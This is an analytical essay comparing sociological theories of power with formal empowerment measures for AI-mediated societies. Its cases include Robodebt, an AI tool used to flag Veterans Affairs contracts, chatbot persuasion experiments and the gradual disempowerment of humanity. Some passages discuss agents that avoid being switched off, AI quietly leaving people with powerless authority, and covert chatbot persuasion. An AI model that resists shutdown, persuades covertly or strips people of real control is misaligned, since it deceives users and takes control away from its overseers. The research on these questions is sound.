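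Compliance stayed surprisingly high after people began to question the scheme's legitimacy. By early 2017 recipients were disputing their debts in the press and online. That March a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed its method, and few other recipients heard of the ruling because such rulings normally went unpublished. Of the people with unlawful debts, 88 percent eventually paid at least part of them.

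The agency could also collect these payments without the person's obedience, by deducting money from later benefits or seizing tax refunds. It took a refund of about A$1,700 from Deanna Amato, who sued. In November 2019 the Federal Court declared her debt invalid, with the government's consent. The government stopped relying on averaging alone, and in 2020 it promised to repay the money. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

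Parsons expected a power-holder whose legitimacy is in doubt to turn to surer methods, such as seizing refunds. But Luhmann's distinction between lawful and unlawful power explains the end of Robodebt better than the comparison with a bank run does. Depositors join a run when they see other people queuing outside the bank, whereas each Robodebt recipient opened the letter at home and couldn't tell how many others were refusing to pay. One woman with a good lawyer could make the state back down without the other 433,000 joining her, though it still took more than three years.

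### What Luhmann expected in 1966

Luhmann studied office computers early in his career, at a research institute for public administration in Speyer. Some German lawyers argued at the time that laws are addressed to human beings, so machines can't apply them, and that technicians might end up in charge. In a 1966 lecture, reprinted in *Reform und Beratung*, Luhmann (2020) called these worries poorly thought out. He argued that the state's task is to make binding decisions, and that a modern administration already tries to make it irrelevant who decides. In his example, an official called Adam Kunze is supposed to apply the rules and keep his personal style out of the files. Luhmann thought automation would take this principle to its conclusion.

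Luhmann was more worried that automation might creep towards the core of administrative decisions without anyone deciding that it should. He saw a parallel in road deaths. If the West German chancellor were asked to execute 12,000 to 14,000 randomly chosen people a year so that everyone else could drive, he would surely refuse. But about that many people died on the roads each year, and the country put up with it because nobody had to make the decision.

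Robodebt also broke a rule that Luhmann stated in the lecture. He said that pension insurers may not use their computers to save money on pensions, because the law fixes what each person gets. He described programming as rearranging a law into a series of yes-or-no steps. Robodebt went further than that, because benefits depended on what a person had earned in each fortnight, and the program substituted an average that might be wrong for all 26 fortnights in the year.

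In *Recht und Automation in der öffentlichen Verwaltung*, Luhmann (1966) warned that automation makes each step of administration simpler but the system as a whole more complicated, so the difficulties move from daily work into planning. Robodebt moved some of these difficulties outside the administration. Instead of officials asking employers for wage records, former students and casual workers had to look for payslips several years old.

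### Decisions that somebody else signs

Luhmann expected a computer to process routine cases and, when it reached one that needed judgement, to stop and print out the file for an official. Today, an AI model often does the reading and judging, and a person only signs the decision.

In March 2025 an engineer from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, wrote a program for the US Department of Veterans Affairs. It used a language model to pick out contracts the department could do without, which it labelled "munchable". ProPublica obtained the code and reported in June that the program had flagged more than 2,000 contracts. The program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The engineer said that nobody should simply run his code and follow its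 output. The department cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research.

The terminations were binding because officials made them under a standard clause that lets the US government end a contract when it chooses. A contractor who received a notice had to stop work even if the model had misread the contract. In Robodebt, a similar error made the debts invalid, because a debt requires evidence that the person owes the money. Whether an AI system's mistake invalidates a decision based on it therefore depends on whether the law requires the power-holder to have a good reason.

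An official who spent an hour checking each of the 2,000 contracts would need about a year. Without such checks, the official accepts the model's conclusions without seeing the evidence, which is an example of what Luhmann calls uncertainty absorption. Parsons would say that the model has influence over the official, who takes its list on trust. Neither would say that the model has power, since an official can ignore the list without breaking any duty to the model. If a superior has ordered staff to follow the list, the superior holds the power. This view assigns responsibility sensibly, but it can hide how little the person who signs has decided.

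### Persuasion by chatbot

The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from four experiments with 6,923 people, which Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

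The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament, professional charity canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Most of them competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the policies and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved people, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
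|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and made it write messages as short as the debaters', its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

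In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

Parsons would call this influence rather than power, because the AI changed what people wanted to do without changing their situation, and they faced no penalty for keeping the whole pound. Simon (2026) similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. In practice, people can't inspect 37 claims in 14 minutes. Whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. They took much of what they read on trust, and Parsons thought influence works through this kind of trust.

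Influence also differs from power in that disclosing its purpose can weaken it. A tax demand is no less effective when the tax office says what it wants. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 60 British policy issues in which the chatbot became less persuasive on every issue when people were shown, before the chat, its instructions to persuade them. A simple label had only a small effect. This fits poorly with Parsons's claim that shared membership in a group backs influence, because people seem to care more about what a chatbot is trying to do than about whether it belongs to their group.

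The effects of a single conversation also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

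A chatbot that talks to somebody every day might make up for this by repetition. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this idea by randomly dividing 3,160 people into three groups. The first group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

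The covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people to listen to an argument.

This conclusion is reasonable, though the covert chatbot could argue only when its users raised the subject, and people may raise other subjects more often. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that there is no evidence that AI persuasion works outside studies. Still, in Parsons's theory, influence can become power once people vote on the basis of it, because an election's result binds everyone. A small effect could then matter, especially if one company supplies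 the chatbots that millions of voters use.

### Payments that the system won't make

From 2016 to 2023, the Australian government put 80 percent of some people's welfare payments on a debit card in selected areas, some with large Aboriginal populations. The card blocked cash withdrawals and payments for alcohol or gambling.

The government could instead have banned these people from buying beer and fined them if they did, which would have been power in Luhmann's sense. Each person would have had to choose between obeying and risking a fine, and the police would have had to catch those who disobeyed. With the card, they had no order to obey or disobey at the till. For Luhmann this is compulsion, and Parsons would have classed it with towing away a badly parked car.

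Under Luhmann's theory, there is still power elsewhere in the scheme. The minister could instruct officials, the company that ran the card had a contract it didn't want to lose, and retailers had to follow the rules to accept the card. All of them could have refused and faced consequences. So the card moved power from the relation between the state and the cardholder to the relations among the people who ran the system.

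This analysis is useful, but a researcher who looked only for power over cardholders would conclude that the state had less of it with the card than it would have had with a ban, even though the card controlled their spending more tightly. Empowerment gives the more natural answer, because it falls as soon as the card blocks purchases that a person could otherwise have made.

Software also weakens Luhmann's argument that compulsion takes too much work to use widely. Once somebody has written the rule about alcohol, a computer can apply it to a million purchases with almost no extra work. The argument still holds for anything that requires initiative, since a card that blocks beer purchases can't make someone write a good job application.

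Governments also learn from refusals. Millions of people didn't pay Britain's poll tax, which helped convince ministers that they had to abolish it. A card that blocks disobedience produces the same record of compliance whether people think the rule is fair or hate it. Some cardholders got around the block, for instance by buying groceries for friends in exchange for cash, but the government learned much less from this than it would have from open refusal. Also, someone accused of breaking a ban can defend themselves in court before paying the fine, while a customer whose payment is blocked can only complain afterwards.

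AI can make this worse. Everyone knew that the card wouldn't buy alcohol. But a bank's machine-learning model may block a payment as suspicious under a rule that nobody wrote down, so the customer can't know what to do differently next time.

### Whether a machine can take part in communication

In Luhmann's theory, a machine could take part in society only by communicating. He thought communication combines three selections: a piece of information, a way of expressing it, and somebody's understanding of both. In a Robodebt letter, the information was a sum of money, expressed as an official notice. The communication was complete when the recipient read the letter as a demand for payment rather than, say, an advertisement.

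The Italian sociologist Elena Esposito, who built on Luhmann's theory, noticed that machines can take part in communication if the reader's understanding is what completes it, because the sender then needn't have had any thoughts. In *Artificial Communication?* (2017), she argued that algorithms have improved by imitating people's ability to communicate rather than their ability to think.

The harder part is double contingency, which requires that either side could act otherwise. A dictionary doesn't meet this requirement because it gives everyone the same answer, but an algorithm that learns from web users can surprise the person using it. For example, a search engine may rank pages partly by the links other people have made, and may produce an order that no single person had in mind. Esposito called this "virtual double contingency", because the algorithm's unpredictability comes from web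 users. In her later book *Artificial Communication*, she concluded that machines may contribute to social intelligence because people have learned to communicate with them, not because machines have learned to think like people.

Keenan and Sokol (2023) take a stricter view in *Mind the Gap!*, which applies Luhmann's theory to AI systems that explain their decisions. They write that technology doesn't communicate and that computers belong to the environment of communication. This is faithful to Luhmann, but it does little to distinguish machines from people, because he put people in that environment too.

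In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) accepts Esposito's account and looks for the difference between people and chatbots in what people owe each other. The paper draws on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom asserting something means taking on a commitment. If a builder says that a wall is safe, other people may ask for her reasons and hold her to what she said. A chatbot can produce the same sentence, and people can use it, but only people judge whether it is correct and answer for it, and it counts for something only if people take it up. For Fenoglio, this stays true however capable the model is, because you can take on a commitment only if others can challenge and sanction you.

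One objection to treating a machine as a subordinate is that it has nothing to fear from a sanction. A manager can't threaten a chatbot with loss of wages. If Luhmann's avoidance alternative requires the subordinate to have something to lose, a machine can't be a subordinate in his sense. People can change its behavior by retraining it, but that is closer to repairing it than to giving it an order.

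The objection matters less when the machine sends the demand. A Robodebt letter worked because the recipient had something to lose and the agency could enforce the debt, even though the computer had nothing to fear. The machine's indifference may even make the threat more credible. An employer may be reluctant to dismiss someone who is hard to replace, but no such reluctance holds back a speed camera. The people who run the camera still prefer drivers to slow down, since they have to deal with the appeals.

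When a machine receives demands, the objection is strong against today's chatbots but not decisive. Luhmann's mechanism requires a preference between outcomes, which needn't involve feelings. A company feels nothing when a court fines it, but it has money to lose and managers who act to keep it. Turner and colleagues proved that for most goals, in many environments, an optimal agent would avoid being switched off. Somebody could threaten such an agent with shutdown, provided it understood the threat and expected to be spared if it complied. The threat would give the agent something to avoid, but not the standing Fenoglio has in mind, in which others can hold it to its word.

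Luhmann warned against assuming that machines have fixed limits. In a 1966 book, quoted in *Luhmann, on Algorithms, in 1966* (2023), he observed that whenever people state precisely why a task needs a human being, they lay the groundwork for a program that can do it. Yet in his lecture of the same year he assumed such a limit himself, saying that a machine could never fill in the background to a brief hint as people do, something language models now do all the time.

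Fenoglio's criterion avoids this because it isn't a task. Improving the model can't meet it, but changing the law might, and Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position. Suppose a law let an AI system own money and made it pay damages for breaking a contract. If the system kept its promises in order to keep its money, the sanction would work on the system itself. If only its owner worried about the damages, a court could still threaten only the owner.

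## Which description fits AI-mediated societies better

Researchers who start from people's options can disagree with those who start from what makes demands effective, as they would about the Australian payment card.

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of these two approaches. Mile compares the concept of power as a medium with other theories of society and argues that it has a clear advantage, partly because both sociologists and political scientists can use it. Fenoglio applies Luhmann's theory of communication, not his theory of power, to language models. Heitzig and Potham compare their measure mainly with other formal measures. The argument that follows is therefore original to this report.

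### The case for starting with the system

The case for preferring Parsons's and Luhmann's approach has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What a demand achieves depends on what people expect each other to do.
2. AI systems can change those expectations for many people at once.
3. Agent-indexed measures, such as empowerment, take the expectations as given.
4. So these measures miss the process by which AI changes power.

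The first premise is true of most demands that need people's cooperation, as Parsons's comparison with a bank run suggests, but not of everything a state does. A card that blocks beer purchases works regardless of what cardholders expect of each other. If machines replaced most soldiers and police officers, a ruler would also have less reason to worry that a guard might open the barrier, as Harald Jäger did. The premise may therefore become less true in the societies that worry people most.

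The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot barely changed people's views on economic policy. It may be easier to change what people believe about their neighbours. In 2011 the British tax authority told some late payers that nine out of ten people paid on time and that they were among the few who hadn't. The message raised the share who paid within about three weeks by about five percentage points. A chatbot that millions of people consulted about their taxes could have a similar effect without arguing for anything. The premise is therefore plausible, but nobody has yet shown an AI system doing this to a whole country.

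The third premise is true of most published measures. Heitzig and Potham are the main exception, since they include people's beliefs in the model. But they kept those beliefs fixed in their 2025 version, partly to avoid cases in which a group could settle into more than one stable pattern of behaviour. Parsons and Luhmann were interested in these cases, which include the office where employees watch each other.

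A good enough model can include all this, as the office example showed. Nothing in the definition of empowerment or POWER rules out such a model, so the conclusion does not hold as stated.

Suppose one researcher thinks people pay a tax because they fear fines, and another thinks they pay because they consider it rightful. They would build different models, so they could get different numbers from the same formula when the government hires more bailiffs. They can't use the formula to decide which model is right, so they need a theory of why people obey. Parsons and Luhmann each offer such a theory, but neither provides figures for the model.

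### The case for starting with people

Medium theories have their own weaknesses. They provide no numerical measure of power, they don't identify who lost it, and Luhmann's version doesn't explain why losing it matters to people.

A researcher can score a whole society without using an agent-indexed measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates human influence over civilization from 0, for no meaningful agency, to 1, for strong and effective influence. But someone has to judge which kinds of influence count, and the score doesn't show how that influence is distributed among people. A score of 0.5 could describe a world in which everyone had lost some influence, or one in which a few thousand people had kept all of theirs.

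*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues stress that control is always relative to somebody, so the same event can leave one group in control and another without it. It is also relative to a level, since someone may lose control of small matters and keep control of more important ones.

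A defender could answer that Luhmann's circuits can be used to identify losers. If ministers start taking bills from an AI system instead of from their party, the party has lost its place in the official circuit. This answer works well for parties, ministries and other organizations, but less well for individuals, because the shopkeeper is a voter in one part of the circuit and a taxpayer in another, and may gain in one role while losing in the other.

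Luhmann's theory also doesn't explain why the shopkeeper's loss would be bad. Bales asks in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* what it means for AI to have disempowered people, and Chin and colleagues summarize three answers from his work. AI systems might exercise power over people (domination), undermine people's ability to get desirable things (incapacitation), or play the key role in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). Luhmann's concept of power fits domination best, formal measures fit incapacitation, and the circuits between voters and government fit disenfranchisement. But each answer describes something that happens to people, whom Luhmann placed outside society.

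Luhmann's defenders can reply that his theory can describe how power works without also judging it, just as one can explain a famine without a theory of why hunger is bad. The judgment can rest on a separate standard, such as Habermas's test of whether citizens can interrupt the routine.

The formal measures need an outside standard too. Heitzig and Potham assume that a person's power depends only on how attainable the possible goals are, not on what they are. Someone who gains four television channels and loses the ability to choose between four governments could therefore keep the same score. They justify increasing people's power by appealing to a duty to empower others, especially those with little power. That duty is an ethical premise, not a result of the mathematics. Still, their measure at least assigns power to individual people, so any loss of power is a loss for someone.

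### Gradual disempowerment

The most useful test of the two approaches is a scenario in which people lose power without anyone taking it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen to all of humanity, and that the loss could become permanent.

Kulveit and colleagues start by claiming that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need people to function. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Companies therefore need people as workers and customers, while governments need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states to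 become more responsive. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits how much damage it can do before it dies out.

If AI systems do this work better and more cheaply, institutions lose much of their reason to look after people. Companies that keep humans in charge fall behind those that don't, and states face similar pressure from rival states. The three systems can also make each other worse, as when companies use profits from automation to lobby for rules that favour more automation. Attempts to fix this may only move the problem. For example, if the government supports everyone who has lost their wages, those people come to depend on payments from a government that no longer depends on their taxes.

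Kulveit and colleagues propose several indicators to monitor, and admit that there is often no outside standard for judging the results. Some of their claims and indicators are about what people can do, and others are about how money, support or decisions move between parts of society.

| Claim or indicator | What it mainly describes |
|---|---|
| Whether people can afford land, energy and food | People's options |
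| Whether people can understand the law, judged by how complex legislation is | People's options |
| The share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Who decides |
| Labour's share of national income | Circulation of money |
| How well democratic procedures still affect policy | Circulation of power |
| AI's part in lobbying and financial regulation | Conversion of money into power |

Kulveit and colleagues describe lobbying and financial regulation as methods for "translating power between societal systems", which is close to Parsons's idea of exchanges between subsystems. But their definition of disempowerment is about agents. People are disempowered when they can't meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes.

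The central claim, that institutions serve people because they need them, doesn't fit neatly into either group. It concerns what one party would lose if another refused to cooperate. In Luhmann's terms, a general strike is an avoidance alternative for the government. Automation gives the government less reason to fear a strike, just as an employer has less reason to fear losing an employee who is easy to replace. A formal measure can also capture this if it includes the harm one agent could do to another, as in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*. Measured this way, citizens' power over a government falls as the government needs their work less. The measure could therefore detect the change Kulveit and colleagues fear before people had lost any comforts or legal rights.

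Their indicator of how many decisions AI makes is harder to interpret. Directors who leave pricing to an AI system may control their company more firmly than before, if the system does what they want. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, similarly treats deferring to a chatbot as disempowering only when it has certain effects, such as distorting a person's view of reality or leading to value judgements that aren't really the person's own.

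### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in scenarios like this one hardly fight back. He says Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that speeds up the loss of influence but none that slows it down. He attributes this to their view of society as a set of interacting systems, which he thinks explains agency and conflict poorly. He cites Mills, who criticized Parsons in much the same way.

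New technology has often provoked organized resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on its use. Jedlička expects societies to take different paths because the European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions. He also thinks people may react to advanced AI before it arrives. If the reaction becomes strong enough to change how people develop, use or govern AI, he calls it a "social singularity".

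This criticism is persuasive against a smooth, worldwide decline, but less so against the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe. The writers won because the studios still needed their scripts, and a strike by people whom nobody needs would be much weaker. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and it needed those soldiers to obey. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but think that automated surveillance and weapons could make it ineffective. Jedlička concedes that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts it.

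His criticism doesn't support the agent-indexed measures either. Most of them describe separate agents who choose actions, whereas a movement needs people who recognize a common grievance and persuade each other to act on it. Luhmann's theory allows for a power-holder who can't respond to a challenge, but it explains little about how people organize that challenge.

Tom Davidson makes a different objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes. He argues that even if human labour became worthless, people would still own companies, land and computers, and could live on the income. Only a small fraction of people own much capital, so he expects economic power to become very concentrated. But he doesn't see why the few who held it would lose control if their AI systems did what they wanted. He guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite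 having obedient AI are about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

In answer to the point about ownership, Kulveit and colleagues cite English landowners, who began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. However, they lost it to other people, so the example also fits Davidson's prediction. He seems right that "humanity" is too large a unit here. A description that distinguishes owners, officials and everyone else would be more useful, which favours measures that require the user to specify whose power they mean.

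Davidson also thinks people could use AI to help them deal with a gradual problem as it emerged. That is reasonable if they notice the problem while they still have leverage. Later in the notes, he describes a world where most people prefer AI systems that play down the risk, and he finds the scenario more convincing than he expected.

In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett suggested that a peaceful decline in human power could be good from an impartial point of view. He compared it to the decline of the aristocracy during the industrial revolution, which few people regret. But a duke who lost influence still had his legal rights, and many other people gained. If AI systems replaced everyone, the comparison would hold only if those systems had interests that mattered morally. Luhmann's theory could describe how decisions moved away from dukes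 in one case and people in the other, but it gives no reason to welcome one change and resist the other.

An outcome resembling gradual disempowerment may not require competition. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI system, with a correctly specified goal of promoting human welfare, could find it rational to leave people with authority that has no force. This outcome would come from one agent's strategy, so a researcher who looked only at pressures across society would miss it.

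### A company that holds no office

Suppose a company supplies the AI software that three ministries use to process their cases, and can switch it off for each ministry separately. The company holds no public office and has made no demands. Its on-off choices have 2³ = 8 possible results, so it has 3 bits of empowerment.

For Parsons, the company has money and perhaps influence, but its ability to switch off the software isn't power, because nobody has a binding obligation to do what it wants. It could use its money to get a law passed, and officials would then use power on its behalf. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of tobacco companies, which spent decades influencing governments and public attitudes. Parsons's account explains well how money and influence are converted into power, but it would draw attention to the company rather late.

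For Luhmann, the company has power as soon as ministers obey its demands to avoid losing the software. The company might not even have to make demands, since Luhmann recognized that subordinates can guess what a superior wants. A minister might quietly drop a plan to tax the company, and an outside observer would see no demand, no refusal and perhaps no record of the plan.

Empowerment measures the options the company has before it uses them, but not how much each one matters. If all three ministries installed a reliable backup, the company could still switch off its software and see its own servers go idle, so its empowerment would still be 3 bits, even though it could do the ministries almost no harm. Luhmann's question about what the ministries want to avoid is more useful here, and so is a formal measure of the harm the company could do.

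After Russia's invasion in 2022, the Ukrainian army came to rely on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Musk refused a request to extend the service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. He held no office in Ukraine and gave its navy no order, but his refusal restricted what it could do. In June 2023 the US Defense Department said it had contracted with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine, which turned part of Musk's choice into an obligation. An agent-indexed measure would have drawn attention to his options from the start, but Parsons's theory better explains what the contract changed.

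### Voters whom officials no longer need

Suppose citizens keep every legal right but officials no longer need their support. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a possible future in which elections continue but representatives merely approve what AI systems recommend. In that future, people can't follow the systems' reasoning, so democracy is mostly a formality.

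A measure of one voter's power would hardly change if officials secretly ignored the ballots and tossed a coin instead. Suppose a million other people each vote by tossing a coin. One more vote then decides the election about once in 1,250 times, so a voter's chance of getting her preferred candidate is about 50.04 percent. If the officials toss a coin instead, her chance is 50 percent.

The voters as a group lose much more. If they all agreed on a candidate, their chance of getting that candidate would fall from 100 percent to 50. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could define group power this way, but their main formula adds up the power of individuals. The voter case is a strong reason to use the group version, though that version requires the modeller to say which groups could really act together.

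Officials' dependence on citizens may also change long before anyone ignores a ballot. The following figures are invented.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Government revenue | 100 | 300 |
| Revenue from taxes on wages | 80 | 30 |
| Share of revenue lost if workers stop paying | 80% | 10% |

The government can now spend three times as much on its citizens, who may have better schools, hospitals and pensions than before. Their personal options have grown, but they have less influence over the government. A measure of what each citizen can achieve might therefore rise during the same change that puts them at risk.

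Parsons's circuit between voters and government explains the danger better, because leaders can do more without voters' support if machines carry out their decisions. But automated enforcement would also make it easier for leaders to fall back on force, so Parsons's comparison with a bank run would no longer describe what happens to an unpopular government.

States that depend on oil revenue offer a partial comparison. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, warns that governments funded by AI would have little incentive to look after their citizens. The tax would make governments rely more on AI revenue, so it could worsen the problem unless citizens also gained firm control over the money.

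Kuwait, whose government gets most of its income from oil, has had an elected parliament since the 1960s, but its rulers have repeatedly suspended it, most recently in 2024. Norway also has a lot of oil but remains one of the world's most stable democracies. It had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it still taxes its citizens heavily. The contrast suggests that a government's dependence on its citizens matters, but so do laws and habits. This limits the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, though even Norway's institutions rely on people to staff them.

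### Explanation, measurement, early warning and responsibility

Neither approach is better for every purpose.

| | Medium theories | Agent-indexed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Stronger on why people obey and how that changes | Only as good as the model of behaviour |
| Measurement | Indirect signs, such as refusals and enforcement | A number, for a specified agent and model |
| Early warning | Better at spotting fragile obedience | Better at spotting unused options and dependence |
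| Responsibility | Who had a duty or issued the decision | Who could have acted differently |

Medium theories explain societies better than formal measures do wherever people's behaviour depends on what they expect of each other. This advantage is smaller where machines act without anyone's cooperation. For example, modelling how automated police restrict people's movements doesn't require a theory of legitimacy.

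The formal measures are better for measuring power, mainly because they require the user to specify whose power is being measured and over what period. Their precision can mislead in a real society, since nobody knows how each citizen would respond to each possible government. A count of unpaid tax bills is cruder but much easier to check.

Neither approach is likely to predict the date of a crisis. Jedlička points out that revolutions often surprise even their participants. For tracking slower changes, Heitzig and Potham's suggestion for discouraging dependence on an AI system is promising. They would make the system plan as if it might at some point start acting at random or even trying to reduce people's power. One could monitor a society in a similar way, by calculating what citizens could still achieve if the AI systems or officials they relied on stopped cooperating. If they could achieve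 much less than they can now, that would be a warning, even if everyone were currently content.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people may not notice a loss of cultural influence, because AI could change what they want along with what they get. Boycotts, elections and public consultations would then give little warning. The loss would also be hard to detect with Parsons's and Luhmann's theories, since people who have no wish to refuse a demand look much like people who accept it as rightful. Measures based on the goals people might have, rather than those they now have, could still show that their choices had narrowed.

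Responsibility is hardest to assign when each person follows a reasonable incentive. Suppose a minister automates a department to save money, a company sells the software, and voters enjoy lower taxes. Guzzini's complaint about Luhmann applies here, because describing the result as society's evolution makes it easy for everyone to avoid explaining what they did. An agent-indexed measure can show that the minister could have kept trained staff as a backup, and roughly what citizens lost when she didn't, but establishing that she had a duty to keep them requires looking at the law, her promises and the authority of her office, which are closer to what Parsons studied.
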